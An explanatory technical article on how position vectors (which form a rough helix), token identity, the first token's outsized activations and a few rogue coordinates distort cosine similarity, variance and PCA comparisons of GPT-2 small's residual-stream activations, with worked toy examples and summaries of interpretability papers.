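# Position and token identity in the similarity of GPT-2's residual-stream activations

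## GPT-2's residual stream and how similarity in it is measured

GPT-2 is a neural network language model, released by OpenAI in 2019, that takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. At every step through the text, it computes long vectors of numbers. Researchers compare these vectors between texts to study what information about a text the model represents. When texts that share a property, such as being about football or being favourable film reviews, have similar vectors, researchers often infer that the model has a direction for that property, meaning a line through its space of vectors along which the property increases.

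Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, write that language models place words with similar meanings at nearby points, and that people then assume the converse, that nearby points stand for similar words. They argue that the converse fails for whole sentences in BERT and related text encoders. There is also a simpler reason to doubt it in GPT-2, which computes a separate vector for each position in the text. That vector depends on the position and the word there, as well as on what the text is about.

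Suppose a researcher compares positive and negative film reviews using the vector at the last token of each, because GPT-2 has processed the whole review only at that point. If the positive reviews are shorter, their vectors might come from around position 20 and those of the negative reviews from around position 60. If the positive reviews also tend to end in an exclamation mark, the two groups differ in token as well. The vectors may then form two clusters separated by review length or exclamation marks, with sentiment contributing little or nothing.

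### How GPT-2 builds an activation

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of different sizes and called only the largest one GPT-2. It has about 1.5 billion parameters. Much of the research on GPT-2's internals uses the smallest model, now usually called GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and residual-stream vectors with 768 coordinates. It accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark.

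Token identity, meaning which vocabulary item is at a given position, is slightly more specific than word identity. The *GPT-2* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software for running the model gives the example of "Hello", which is item 15,496 at the start of a text and item 18,435 after a space. A researcher who keeps the word the same may therefore still be comparing two different tokens.

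GPT-2 stores one learned vector for each vocabulary item and one for each of the 1,024 positions. Write xₜ for the token at position t, counting from 0 as most of the literature does. The vector that enters the first layer is a plain sum:

h₀(t) = e(xₜ) + pₜ

Here e(xₜ) is the token vector and pₜ is the position vector. The position vectors are the same for every text, and they trace out a kind of helix.

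Each layer then computes two things. Its attention step brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and its MLP step (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at one position without consulting the others. Both steps add their results to the vector already there. If oⱼ(t) stands for everything layer j adds at position t, the vector after layer k is

hₖ(t) = e(xₜ) + pₜ + o₁(t) + o₂(t) + … + oₖ(t)

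*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In the comparisons below, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one position, after one layer, for one text. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so there are thirteen such vectors at every position, counting the input sum.

Before each attention or MLP step, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to a copy of the residual-stream vector. This subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The vector in the residual stream keeps its original values and length. The model applies a final normalisation after the last layer, before computing its predictions.

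Because the residual stream is additive, whatever enters it stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The token and position vectors can therefore survive, wholly or partly, through all twelve layers and affect comparisons between activations. Later layers may also add information computed from the position or the current token. Attention in GPT-2 covers only the current and earlier positions, so activations at position 0 depend entirely on the first token and its position. If two texts start with the same token, their activations at position 0 are identical after every layer, even if the rest of the text differs.

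### Cosine, distance, principal components and variance share

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Randomly chosen activations often have high cosines with each other, a tendency that researchers call anisotropy, so 0 is the wrong baseline for judging whether two activations are unusually similar. By comparison, directions drawn uniformly at random in 768 dimensions have cosines that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A cosine of 0.3 would be strong evidence of a relationship between two vectors if activations were spread that evenly, but it is not necessarily so for real activations.

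At the input it is easy to see what sharing a position does. The inner product of two input vectors expands into four terms:

(e + p)·(e′ + p′) = e·e′ + e·p′ + p·e′ + p·p′

If both vectors come from the same position, the last term is the squared length of the position vector, which is always positive and does not depend on either text. If both come from the same token, e·e′ is likewise a squared length. If token and position both match, the two vectors are equal.

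Euclidean distance, |u − v|, is the straight-line distance between two points and, unlike cosine similarity, depends on the vectors' lengths. For vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the two measures rank all pairs identically; otherwise they can disagree. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, warn that a few very long vectors can hide the structure among all the others in a plot that depends on distance. GPT-2's first token produces such vectors. Cosine similarity is unaffected by vector length but can be distorted by rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates so large or variable that they almost entirely determine the result.

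Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a whole set of activations, then finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers in this field commonly show a scatterplot of the first two components. Ning and colleagues note that the method assumes that variance corresponds to meaningful structure. If position accounts for most of the variance, the plot will show position, and a topic difference could be in the fortieth component, which is not plotted. Some analyses, including theirs, do not subtract the mean, and the first component then tends to point along the mean.

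To put a number on how much a factor such as position matters, one can sort the activations into groups, one group per position, and ask how much of the total spread lies between the groups. This is the variance share:

variance share = Σ_g n_g |m_g − m|² / Σ_i |h_i − m|²

In the numerator, n_g is the number of activations in group g, m_g is their average, and m is the average of all activations. The denominator sums the squared deviation of every activation h_i from m. A share of 0 means all positions have the same average activation, and a share of 1 means position completely determines the activation. The difference m_g − m is the position component when the groups are positions and the token component when they are tokens.

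Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use a more general version, the R² of a linear regression that predicts the activations from the value of a feature. When the feature is a label and the regression has a separate term for each label, R² on the data used for the fit is the ratio above. They fit the regression on one set of inputs and score it on another. This matters for GPT-2 because averages over small groups partly fit noise. With 1,024 positions and ten activations at each, arbitrary position labels would still explain about 10 percent of the variance in the data used to compute the averages.

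Lampinen and colleagues also point out that when shares of variance are computed separately for two features, they can count the same variance twice unless the features are statistically independent. If every football text in a sample is short and every political text is long, and the researcher uses the activation at the last token of each, the researcher cannot tell from that sample whether a given difference is due to topic or position.

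### Three claims that are easy to run together

A component of the activations can raise their average similarity, account for their variance, or be decodable from them. Papers sometimes conflate these properties, and small made-up vectors are enough to show how much they differ.

Two hypothetical activations, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), have an inner product of 100 and a squared length of 101 each, so their cosine is 0.99. If the mean over the whole population of activations is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The first coordinate supplied all of the similarity, but if it is 10 in every activation, it accounts for none of the variance. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the Euclidean distance between the two activations, which is √2.

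Two activations drawn independently from a population have an average inner product of exactly |m|², the squared length of the mean. A large mean therefore makes all the activations look similar to each other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that adding a constant vector to every activation changes the raw cosine but can leave the cosine after centring (subtracting the mean) unchanged.

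Centring on the overall mean does not remove the effect of position, however. Suppose the first coordinate is again 10 throughout, the second is +3 at an early position and −3 at a late one, and the third is +0.1 in football texts and −0.1 in political ones. If all four combinations are equally common, the cosines are as follows.

| Pair of activations | Raw cosine | Overall mean subtracted | Position component subtracted as well |
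|---|---|---|---|
| Same position, different topic | 1.000 | 0.998 | −1 |
| Same topic, different position | 0.835 | −0.998 | 1 |

The raw cosine similarity is fairly high for every pair of activations. Centring makes the differences between pairs clearer, but these differences reflect position rather than topic. After centring, activations from a football text and a political text at the same position are nearly identical, while those from two football texts at different positions point in roughly opposite directions. Similarity by topic appears only after the position component is removed.

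In this example, position has a variance share of 99.9 percent and topic about 0.1 percent. Position's variance share also equals the average inner product between centred activations at the same position in two unrelated texts, taken over many pairs of texts and all positions, divided by the average squared length of a centred activation. So a factor with a large share will make centred activations look alike whenever the researcher holds that factor fixed.

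A property is linearly decodable if some weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, recovers it. Researchers test this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. In the example, a probe needs only the sign of the third coordinate to recover the topic without error, although topic accounts for a thousandth of the variance and would be invisible in a plot of the leading component. A small share of the variance therefore does not show that the model lacks a property or does not use it. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the broader concern for interpretability that, where a network represents some features only weakly, important parts of its behaviour may be hard to find in its activations unless the researcher already knows what to look for. High probe accuracy for topic also does not show that texts on the same topic have similar activations,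 so it does not support the claim that topic explains an observed similarity.

### What a direction would have to be

"The model has a direction for football" is ambiguous in a related way. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions, as a family of claims. A direction can be a displacement from activations without the property to activations with it, a readout given by the weights of a probe, or one of the pieces that add up to the activation. A displacement and a set of probe weights are both lists of 768 numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, so comparing them by cosine requires a further assumption about geometry.

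*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the additive claim as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is an activation and each cᵢ is the vector for one concept present. GPT-2's input is such a sum by construction, with a token embedding and a position embedding as its two vectors. Any vector that two sums share can make them more similar, and the similarity alone is not enough to identify which vector they share.

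The standard safeguard for displacements is to compare pairs that differ in only one respect. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states this condition explicitly, with the classic example that "men" minus "women" should roughly equal "king" minus "queen". In GPT-2, such a pair can hold position fixed, but it can't hold token identity fixed if the researcher reads the activation at the word that changes. Changing the token is a problem when the claim concerns the topic or mood of a longer text, but harmless when the claim concerns the words themselves.

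Comparisons between whole groups of texts are looser still. If the contributions simply add, the difference between the average activation of group A and that of group B is

(effect of the property) + (difference in average position component) + (difference in average token component) + (effects of anything else that differs)

The position term is zero when both groups have the same mix of positions, and the token term is zero when they have the same mix of tokens. Real layers are not perfectly additive, so matching the two mixes separately may still leave an effect of particular tokens at particular positions. Without any matching, the sizes of the position and token terms have to be measured in GPT-2. The position vectors are the place to start, because anyone can read them from the model's weights without running the model on any text.

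## The helix of position vectors that GPT-2 learns

GPT-2 small stores its position vectors in a table of 1,024 rows and 768 columns. The rows start as small random numbers, and nothing in the architecture requires neighbouring rows to resemble each other, but after training they do. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran a principal component analysis on the rows and found that three dimensions account for about 90 percent of their variance. Plotted in those three dimensions, the rows form a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it, with the first positions at one end and the last at the other.

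### The shape of the curve

Yedidia made the same plot for nine models: the four sizes that OpenAI released and five that Stanford researchers trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Eight of them show a clear helix, but the curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four, is only somewhat helical. The Stanford curves have more loops and are less smooth, and three dimensions capture less of their variance. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows a helix in a much smaller network without MLP steps, so the shape does not depend on MLPs. Related structure appears outside the GPT-2 family. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, found that the position vectors of BERT and ALBERT typically use less than 10 percent of the available dimensions, and that a few slow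 rotations dominate them.

In OpenAI's models, the position vectors fit the helix best after the first 100 positions, and the earlier ones stray from the curve. When Yedidia dropped those 100 rows, the irregularity disappeared and the three-dimensional fit improved substantially, while the Stanford models hardly changed. A separate analysis of the first 100 rows showed that OpenAI's models space the earliest positions further apart. Activations taken from single sentences or short reviews run through GPT-2 therefore come from the positions that the helix describes worst.

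Two positions do not fit the curve. Yedidia left position 0 out of every plot because it is always an outlier, and found that position 1,023, the last one, is also an outlier, but could not see why. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, suggest a reason for the last one. They computed the variance of the coordinates within each position vector, which is roughly its squared length divided by 768, and found it nearly constant except for a very high value at position 0 and a very low one at position 1,023. During training, GPT-2 had no next token to predict at position 1,023, and because attention only runs backwards, the last position vector cannot affect any other prediction. Almost nothing in training therefore moved it away from its small starting value. BERT shows a similar effect across many more positions. 90 percent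 of its pretraining steps used sequences of 128 tokens, and its position vectors beyond that point are noisier and close to zero.

Three dimensions leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained, and capturing the matrix well takes around 30 directions. The leading directions load heavily on about 40 of the 768 coordinates. About 200 coordinates show visible activity, although that count depends on the threshold, and the position vectors are nearly zero in the rest. A single active coordinate, plotted against position, traces a smooth wave between a sine curve and a triangle wave.

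GPT-2's position vectors don't quite form a helix. A perfect helix consists of two sinusoids with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, plus a straight line. The leading components of the matrix of these vectors are sinusoids of different frequencies, and plots of one coordinate against another look more like Lissajous figures, the looping curves produced by combining two oscillations of different frequency. The perfect helix is still a useful model for studying similarity because one can work out its inner products by hand.

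### What a helix does to similarity

Let the position vector at position t be

p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, c(t − 512))

where r is the radius, ω the angle it turns through per position and c the distance it moves along the axis per position. Subtracting 512 puts the middle of the text at the origin. Multiplying two such vectors coordinate by coordinate gives r²(cos ωt cos ωs + sin ωt sin ωs) for the first two coordinates, and the bracket is the formula for the cosine of a difference. So

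p(t)·p(s) = r² cos ω(t − s) + c²(t − 512)(s − 512)

The first term depends only on how far apart the two positions are, and rises and falls with every turn. The second is positive when both positions lie in the same half of the text and negative when they lie in different halves. With r = 1, c = 1/512 and one turn per 500 positions, position 100 compares with other positions as follows.

| Other position | Turns apart | Inner product with position 100 | Cosine |
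|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.995 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 225 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 350 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.46 | −0.26 |

The values of r, c and the period are illustrative, and GPT-2's curve has the frayed start, the two outliers and the extra directions described above. But the real vectors have the same qualitative pattern. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) computed the cosine between every pair of position vectors in all the GPT-2 sizes, then averaged the cosines of pairs the same distance apart. The averages oscillated smoothly and periodically with distance rather than declining steadily.

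The helix makes position a hard confound to detect and correct for. Checking whether texts of more similar length have more similar activations can miss it, because position raises the similarity of texts that end 500 tokens apart and lowers it for texts that end 250 tokens apart. A linear correction for length would remove the part of the effect along the helix's axis but leave the circular part, which is most of the effect in this example. Matching texts closely by length works much better, because the cosine between position vectors ten positions apart is still 0.995. A difference of ten tokens may matter more in the first 100 positions of OpenAI's models, where the vectors are further apart.

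### How much of the input is position

How strongly the helix affects the cosine between two inputs depends on the lengths of the token and position vectors and on the angle between them.

GPT-2's token vectors are nearly perpendicular to its position vectors. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports a maximum cosine of 0.15 between any token vector and any position vector. That maximum comes from a glitch token, one of a few vocabulary items that GPT-2 handles abnormally. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average absolute covariance between the two kinds of vector is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token vector.

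However, small cosines are not strong evidence that training separated tokens from positions. If the roughly 51 million token–position pairs were independent random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine among them would be around 0.2. Comparing whole subspaces gives better evidence. The 30 or so directions that hold most of the position matrix line up mainly with the directions in which token vectors are smallest, and the coordinates most active for position are mostly ones in which token vectors vary little. In reply to a question under his post, Yedidia plotted both sets of vectors in the three dimensions of the helix and confirmed that token vectors have little of their length there. Adding the two vectors, as GPT-2 does, is therefore close to storing them side by side.

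The separation is incomplete because token vectors have a large mean that lies partly in the coordinates position uses. So the leading position directions overlap a little with the strongest token direction, which is almost exactly the direction of the mean. Like any shared mean, this one makes all inputs more similar to each other.

Gibson found that the length of the position vectors varies only moderately past the first 100 positions in the small, medium and large models. In GPT-2 small it is about 3.35. For inputs from ordinary text, the 768 coordinates of e + p have a standard deviation between about 0.15 and 0.175, which corresponds to a length between 4.2 and 4.9. The token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, which puts the token vector's length at about 2.5 to 3.5. The position vector accounts for between 48 and 65 percent of the squared length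 of a typical input.

Rare tokens shift this balance towards the token. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its vector's coordinates, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors. The range of 48 to 65 percent is a share of squared length, not of variance. Position vectors are centred near zero but token vectors are not, so position's share of the variance at the input may lie somewhat outside this range, though it is unlikely to be small.

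If f is position's share of the squared length, and two inputs have about the same lengths, their cosine is approximately

cos(h, h′) ≈ f cos(p, p′) + (1 − f) cos(e, e′)

With f = 0.55 and the cosines from the idealised helix, two unrelated tokens at the same position, with perpendicular token vectors, have a cosine of 0.55. The same token at two positions half a turn apart has a cosine of −0.30 + 0.45 = 0.15. So even before any layer has run, different tokens at the same position can have much more similar activations than the same token at different positions.

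GPT-2's layers weigh position and token identity differently from cosine similarity. The learned scaling in the normalisation before the first attention step shrinks the coordinates in which position is most active. The weights of the first MLP step respond strongly to the main token directions and hardly at all to the main position directions, but the first layer's query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, do respond to the leading position directions. Cosine similarity treats all 768 coordinates alike, so it can be very high for two inputs because of a component to which the first MLP step hardly responds.

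### Why training might produce a helix

Commenters on Yedidia's post suggested that the helix makes it easy for an attention head to look back a fixed number of tokens. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one, and attends most where their inner product is highest. To look back N tokens, it has to match the query from position t with the key from position t − N, using the same weights for every t. This is possible on a helix because turning the curve through the angle ωN and sliding it along its axis moves every point to the one N places earlier. If the position vectors pointed in 1,024 unrelated directions, the head would need to learn each pairing separately.

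Another commenter objected that a straight line has the same property, since sliding along it also moves every point N places back. So relative look-back explains why the spacing is regular but not why the line curls. The usual explanation for the curl is that the vectors have to stay short. A thousand distinguishable points on a straight line would stretch far from the origin, and layer normalisation, which divides by length, would shrink most of the differences between them. A curled line fits into a small region. A circle alone would put later positions on top of earlier ones, but a helix also moves along its axis, which keeps the turns apart.

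Gibson gives a more specific reason for constant length. Layer normalisation divides the input by a quantity proportional to |e + p|, which is about √(|e|² + |p|²) when the two parts are perpendicular. If |p| is the same at every position, this divisor depends only on the token; otherwise, position also affects the size of the token's part after normalisation. For example, a token vector of length 3 has 0.67 of the input's length when the position vector has length 3.35, but only 0.41 when the position vector is twice as long. With a constant |p|, later weights don't have to correct for this effect. However, the argument favours any curve on a sphere, not specifically a helix.

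Kamoda and colleagues directly examined what the first layer does with the position vectors by expanding its attention scores algebraically into six terms, using only the weights. Two of these terms depend on position but not on the tokens present, except through the divisor in layer normalisation. One grows steadily with the position of the earlier token, as a readout along the axis of the helix would. Because future tokens are masked, this term is largest for the nearest tokens that remain. The other compares the two position vectors and oscillates, but is also high for near neighbours. When the two terms are added and converted into attention weights, attention concentrates on recent tokens and the oscillation almost vanishes.

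Kamoda and colleagues then ran the model on OpenWebText and looked at attention from position 500. One head's attention matched the prediction from the position terms. Another head attended mostly to position 500 itself, because the term comparing tokens outweighed the position terms. Of the twelve heads in the first layer, three concentrate on roughly the last five tokens, and six spread their attention over about the last fifty, with less weight on more distant tokens.

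None of this requires exact positions, which would be hard to read from a slow helix. In the idealised version, a query aimed at one position scores the next position only 0.008 percent lower on the circular term. To test whether GPT-2 small needs such fine differences, each run of ten neighbouring position vectors can be replaced by its average, which makes those ten positions indistinguishable at the input. The model still copies strings from earlier in a prompt, with over 99 percent probability on the right next word, and its main previous-token heads (attention heads that look mostly at the token just before) keep nearly the same attention patterns. Performance starts to break down only when the groups contain about 50 to 100 positions.

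The geometry makes this tolerance less surprising. On the idealised helix, averaging the vectors in groups of ten moves none of them more than about 3 degrees around the circle, while averaging in groups of a hundred moves some by 36 degrees. The exact order of neighbouring tokens must come from another source, probably the attention mask, since early layers can work out order from which tokens are visible at each position. When every fifth position is prevented from attending to the one before it in the first four layers, the sharpest previous-token head fails to pick out the previous token at those positions, even with the position vectors intact. Some earlier previous-token heads do depend on position information in the residual stream, but that information lies on a related curve that the first layers have already modified. Blurring this curve severely impairs those heads.

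These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-2 uses the helix to pick out the token exactly N places back, but they are compatible with a coarser use, such as favouring recent text. They come from one model and a narrow set of prompts, and copying a repeated string may be an unusually easy test. The look-back is also not perfectly independent of absolute position, since language models with learned position vectors do noticeably worse on sentences that start at a position other than 0.

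*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* (2025) describes another possible use for the helix, based on how GPT-2 appears to measure the distance between two copies of the same token. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so the difference between two nearby position vectors is roughly proportional to the number of tokens between them. The direction of that difference changes along the curve, so the post's toy network places markers at intervals and gives each one a pair of neurons that are active only nearby. The difference between the two neurons encodes the distance. This fails if the curve passes close to itself, as a repeated circle does, because markers from different stretches would respond together. A helix with well-separated turns avoids this problem.

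In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive sinusoids from the statistics of text instead of from what the network needs to compute. They study word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. For words that lie along a scale, such as months or years, they assume that how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. They prove that, under this assumption, each principal component of the embeddings is a sinusoid along the scale. For months, which wrap around, the components come in sine and cosine pairs and draw circles. For years, which have a beginning and an end, the frequency changes from one component to the next, and plotting one component against another gives Lissajous curves.

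Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the result to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They argue that the symmetry of the co-occurrence statistics determines which shapes the embeddings can form, and the corpus determines how large each component is. For example, chords in Bach's chorales are roughly symmetric under transposition and inversion, and their embeddings form interleaved circles of major and minor chords. Embeddings of objects in the night sky form patterns on a sphere.

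The resemblance to GPT-2's position vectors is close. Positions also form a scale with two ends, and their leading components are sinusoids of different frequencies. The information one token gives about another plausibly depends mainly on the distance between them and hardly on where the pair falls in the text. But neither theorem covers position vectors. Positions do not vary in how often they co-occur, as words do, because every full-length text contains all 1,024 of them. To extend the argument, someone would have to show that training pushes the inner product of two position vectors towards a function of the distance between the positions. If it does, sinusoidal components follow from the same mathematics, and explaining them does not require a head that rotates the helix.

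Any explanation must also account for the models where the pattern is weak or missing. Luo and Love compared several model families with learned position vectors. Among Meta's OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model has oscillations like GPT-2's, but the smallest model and the larger ones do not. In Galactica, trained on academic papers, the smaller models have periodic patterns, while the largest tends towards a plain decline with distance. CodeParrot, which has GPT-2's architecture and was trained on Python code, has its own periodic patterns.

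Luo and Love examined models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that had been trained on neuroscience articles, with the text in its normal order, reversed or scrambled. All three versions show only a weak decline in similarity up to about 450 tokens, a dip below zero and a return to it. The architecture alone therefore does not force a strong oscillation, and Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillation helps GPT-2 or is an artefact of training. Either way, anyone comparing activations has to read the period and strength of the oscillation from the position matrix of the particular model, because a correction worked out on one GPT-2 may be wrong for a retrained copy.

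## The first token and a few outsized coordinates

The helix describes the vectors that enter GPT-2's first layer. From that layer's output onwards, three of the 768 coordinates contribute more to the average cosine between two activations than the other 765 together. The activations at the first position of a text are also much longer than those elsewhere and almost parallel to each other, whatever the token. Both effects can make unrelated texts look similar.

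### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, set out to find which coordinates are responsible for anisotropy. An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is one too:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

Each term is one coordinate's contribution to the cosine. They ran four language models, including GPT-2 small, on 128-token passages from an 85,000-token sample of English Wikipedia. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution over the pairs. These averages add up to the mean cosine, so dividing each one by the mean cosine gives that coordinate's share. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13 percent.

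In GPT-2's last layer, the mean cosine similarity is 0.885, and three coordinates account for about 97 percent of it (76.3, 13.1 and 7.8 percent). In word2vec and GloVe, two older models that assign each word a single fixed vector, no coordinate accounts for more than 11 percent.

If a coordinate is nearly constant, it can account for a large share of the mean cosine and still leave the ranking of pairs mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore recomputed every cosine without the top three coordinates and correlated the results with the originals. The squared correlation, r², is the fraction of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining 765 coordinates explain. In the last layer r² is only 0.23, so the three removed coordinates mostly determine which pairs count as similar.

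They did the same for Euclidean distance, this time removing the three coordinates with the highest variance. The table gives the results for six of GPT-2's thirteen sets of vectors.

| After layer | Mean cosine | Share from top three coordinates | r² for cosine without them | r² for distance without the three most variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.484 | 16% | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 70% | 0.849 | 0.257 |
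| 6 | 0.485 | 74% | 0.684 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.466 | 71% | 0.490 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 81% | 0.352 | 0.974 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 97% | 0.232 | 0.333 |

In the middle layers, distance depends on a few coordinates even more than cosine does. After layer 9, r² for distance is still 0.99 when one coordinate is removed but falls to 0.002 when three are removed, which suggests that several coordinates carry the same information. The first token would produce this pattern if it had extreme values in several coordinates. Layer 11 does not fit this pattern, possibly because more than three coordinates are extreme there.

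Some details of the measurement affect how far these numbers apply elsewhere. The published r² values for removing three coordinates and for removing five are identical to three decimal places in every layer of all four language models. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the true values for three coordinates could be higher. The passages cover only positions 0 to 127, about a quarter of a turn on the idealised helix, so the position vectors in the sample resemble each other, which probably raises the mean cosine at the input. Hugging Face's software, which Timkey and van Schijndel used, returns the last set of vectors after the final normalisation. The learned rescaling in that step may be part of the reason a single coordinate suddenly dominates in that set.

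### The first token

When Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the most variable coordinate in each layer, the tokens at position 0 often formed a separate group. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between the activations of two tokens at position 0 is above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. This holds even when the texts start with different tokens and cover different topics, so the first words of a football report and a political speech will have nearly parallel activations.

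(The figure of 0.623 is higher than the mean cosine over all pairs in the same layers, which is about 0.53. Too few pairs include a first token to explain the gap, so the two figures probably come from different samples.)

Ning and colleagues ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from old books through GPT-2 and measured the lengths of the residual-stream vectors. In the middle layers, the vectors at position 0 were much longer than those at other positions. They also ran each vocabulary item through the model as a one-token text. On average, the resulting vectors were short in the first layers, very long in the middle layers and short again at the end. At later positions, vector length grew gradually with depth but never became as large. The paper describes the model as GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but lists only 12, the number in GPT-2 small, so it is unclear which size the measurements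 describe.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that very few coordinates hold the extra length. They use "activation" for a single number in the vector, and call it massive if its magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the starting token, but in some other models they also occur at full stops, line breaks or words like "of". Sun and colleagues note that Timkey and van Schijndel had already seen values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's second-to-last layer.

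Values of this size distort any statistic that depends on the length of the activations. Suppose that first-token activations have a length of 3,000 and all others a length of 100. In 128-token passages, the first token would account for 88 percent of the total squared length, and position would explain well over 80 percent of the variance even if the other 127 positions all had the same average activation. In 1,024-token passages, the first token would still account for nearly half of the total squared length. A variance share for position that includes position 0 may therefore mostly reflect position 0, and it will change with the number of tokens per passage.

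Averaging the activations over a whole text doesn't solve the problem. With the same vector lengths as before, the first token adds a vector of length 150 to the average for a 20-token review, but only one of length 50 to the average for a 60-token review. The shorter review's average therefore points more towards the first-token direction, so two short reviews can look similar just because they are short.

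Activations with nearly parallel directions can still encode which token came first. Two vectors of length 3,000 with a cosine of 0.99 are about 420 apart, four times the length of an ordinary activation in this example.

Sun and colleagues explain the massive values through attention. The first token is the only one that every position can attend to, which makes it a convenient place to store a constant. Layer normalisation helps keep that constant the same across texts. If one coordinate is 3,000 and the rest are around 3, the standard deviation is about 108, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.03. The attention step then receives almost the same vector whatever the first token was. Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, which in effect adds a fixed vector to the output of the attention step. Sun and colleagues showed in LLaMA2-7B, a larger model from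 Meta, that this added vector is nearly identical across tokens and prompts.

To test the idea, they trained three versions of GPT-2 from scratch: a standard one, one with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and one with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which let the head attend to a constant instead of a token. The massive values disappeared only in the third version, and all three predicted text equally well. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the change to the attention heads and also found much smaller values, but the modified GPT-2 did worse than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Its heads still concentrated their attention, now on the extra key.

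GPT-2's first position is easy to distinguish because its position vector is an outlier from the start. LLaMA has no learned position vectors, but its first token also has massive values. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to a single coordinate in the input to one early MLP step.

### Whether GPT-2's predictions depend on the outsized coordinates

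High similarity would be more informative if the coordinates behind it also determined what GPT-2 predicts. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

Here P(w) is the original probability of token w and Q(w) is its probability after the change. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. Averaged over 10,000 predictions, it is close to 0 for the three coordinates that contribute 97 percent of the mean cosine in the last layer.

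A possible reason is the way GPT-2 computes its probabilities. It scores each token in the vocabulary by the inner product of the token's vector with the final activation, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some coordinates of the token vectors have a large mean and little spread across the vocabulary, so a large value in one of those coordinates of the final activation would shift all the scores almost equally. The rogue dimensions may be among these coordinates, but confirming this would require checking the weights.

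A high cosine in the last layer is poor evidence that GPT-2 treats two texts alike. It can come from coordinates that hardly affect the next token, even when the activations differ in the coordinates that do. A low cosine does not show that the model distinguishes between the texts either, because the activations may differ mainly in coordinates that have little effect on the next token.

The result is less conclusive for earlier layers. Timkey and van Schijndel removed coordinates by setting the learned scale and shift in layer normalisation to zero. GPT-2 normalises only a copy of the residual stream, so before the last layer this method may remove a coordinate from the input to one step but leave it available to all later steps.

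Other experiments have given conflicting results about how much the outliers matter. Owen and colleagues set the massive values to zero at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2's perplexity barely changed, from 30.22 to 30.21, while LLaMA-2-7B's rose from 5.12 to 8,115. So GPT-2 seems not to need the massive values at its first token, though LLaMA does.

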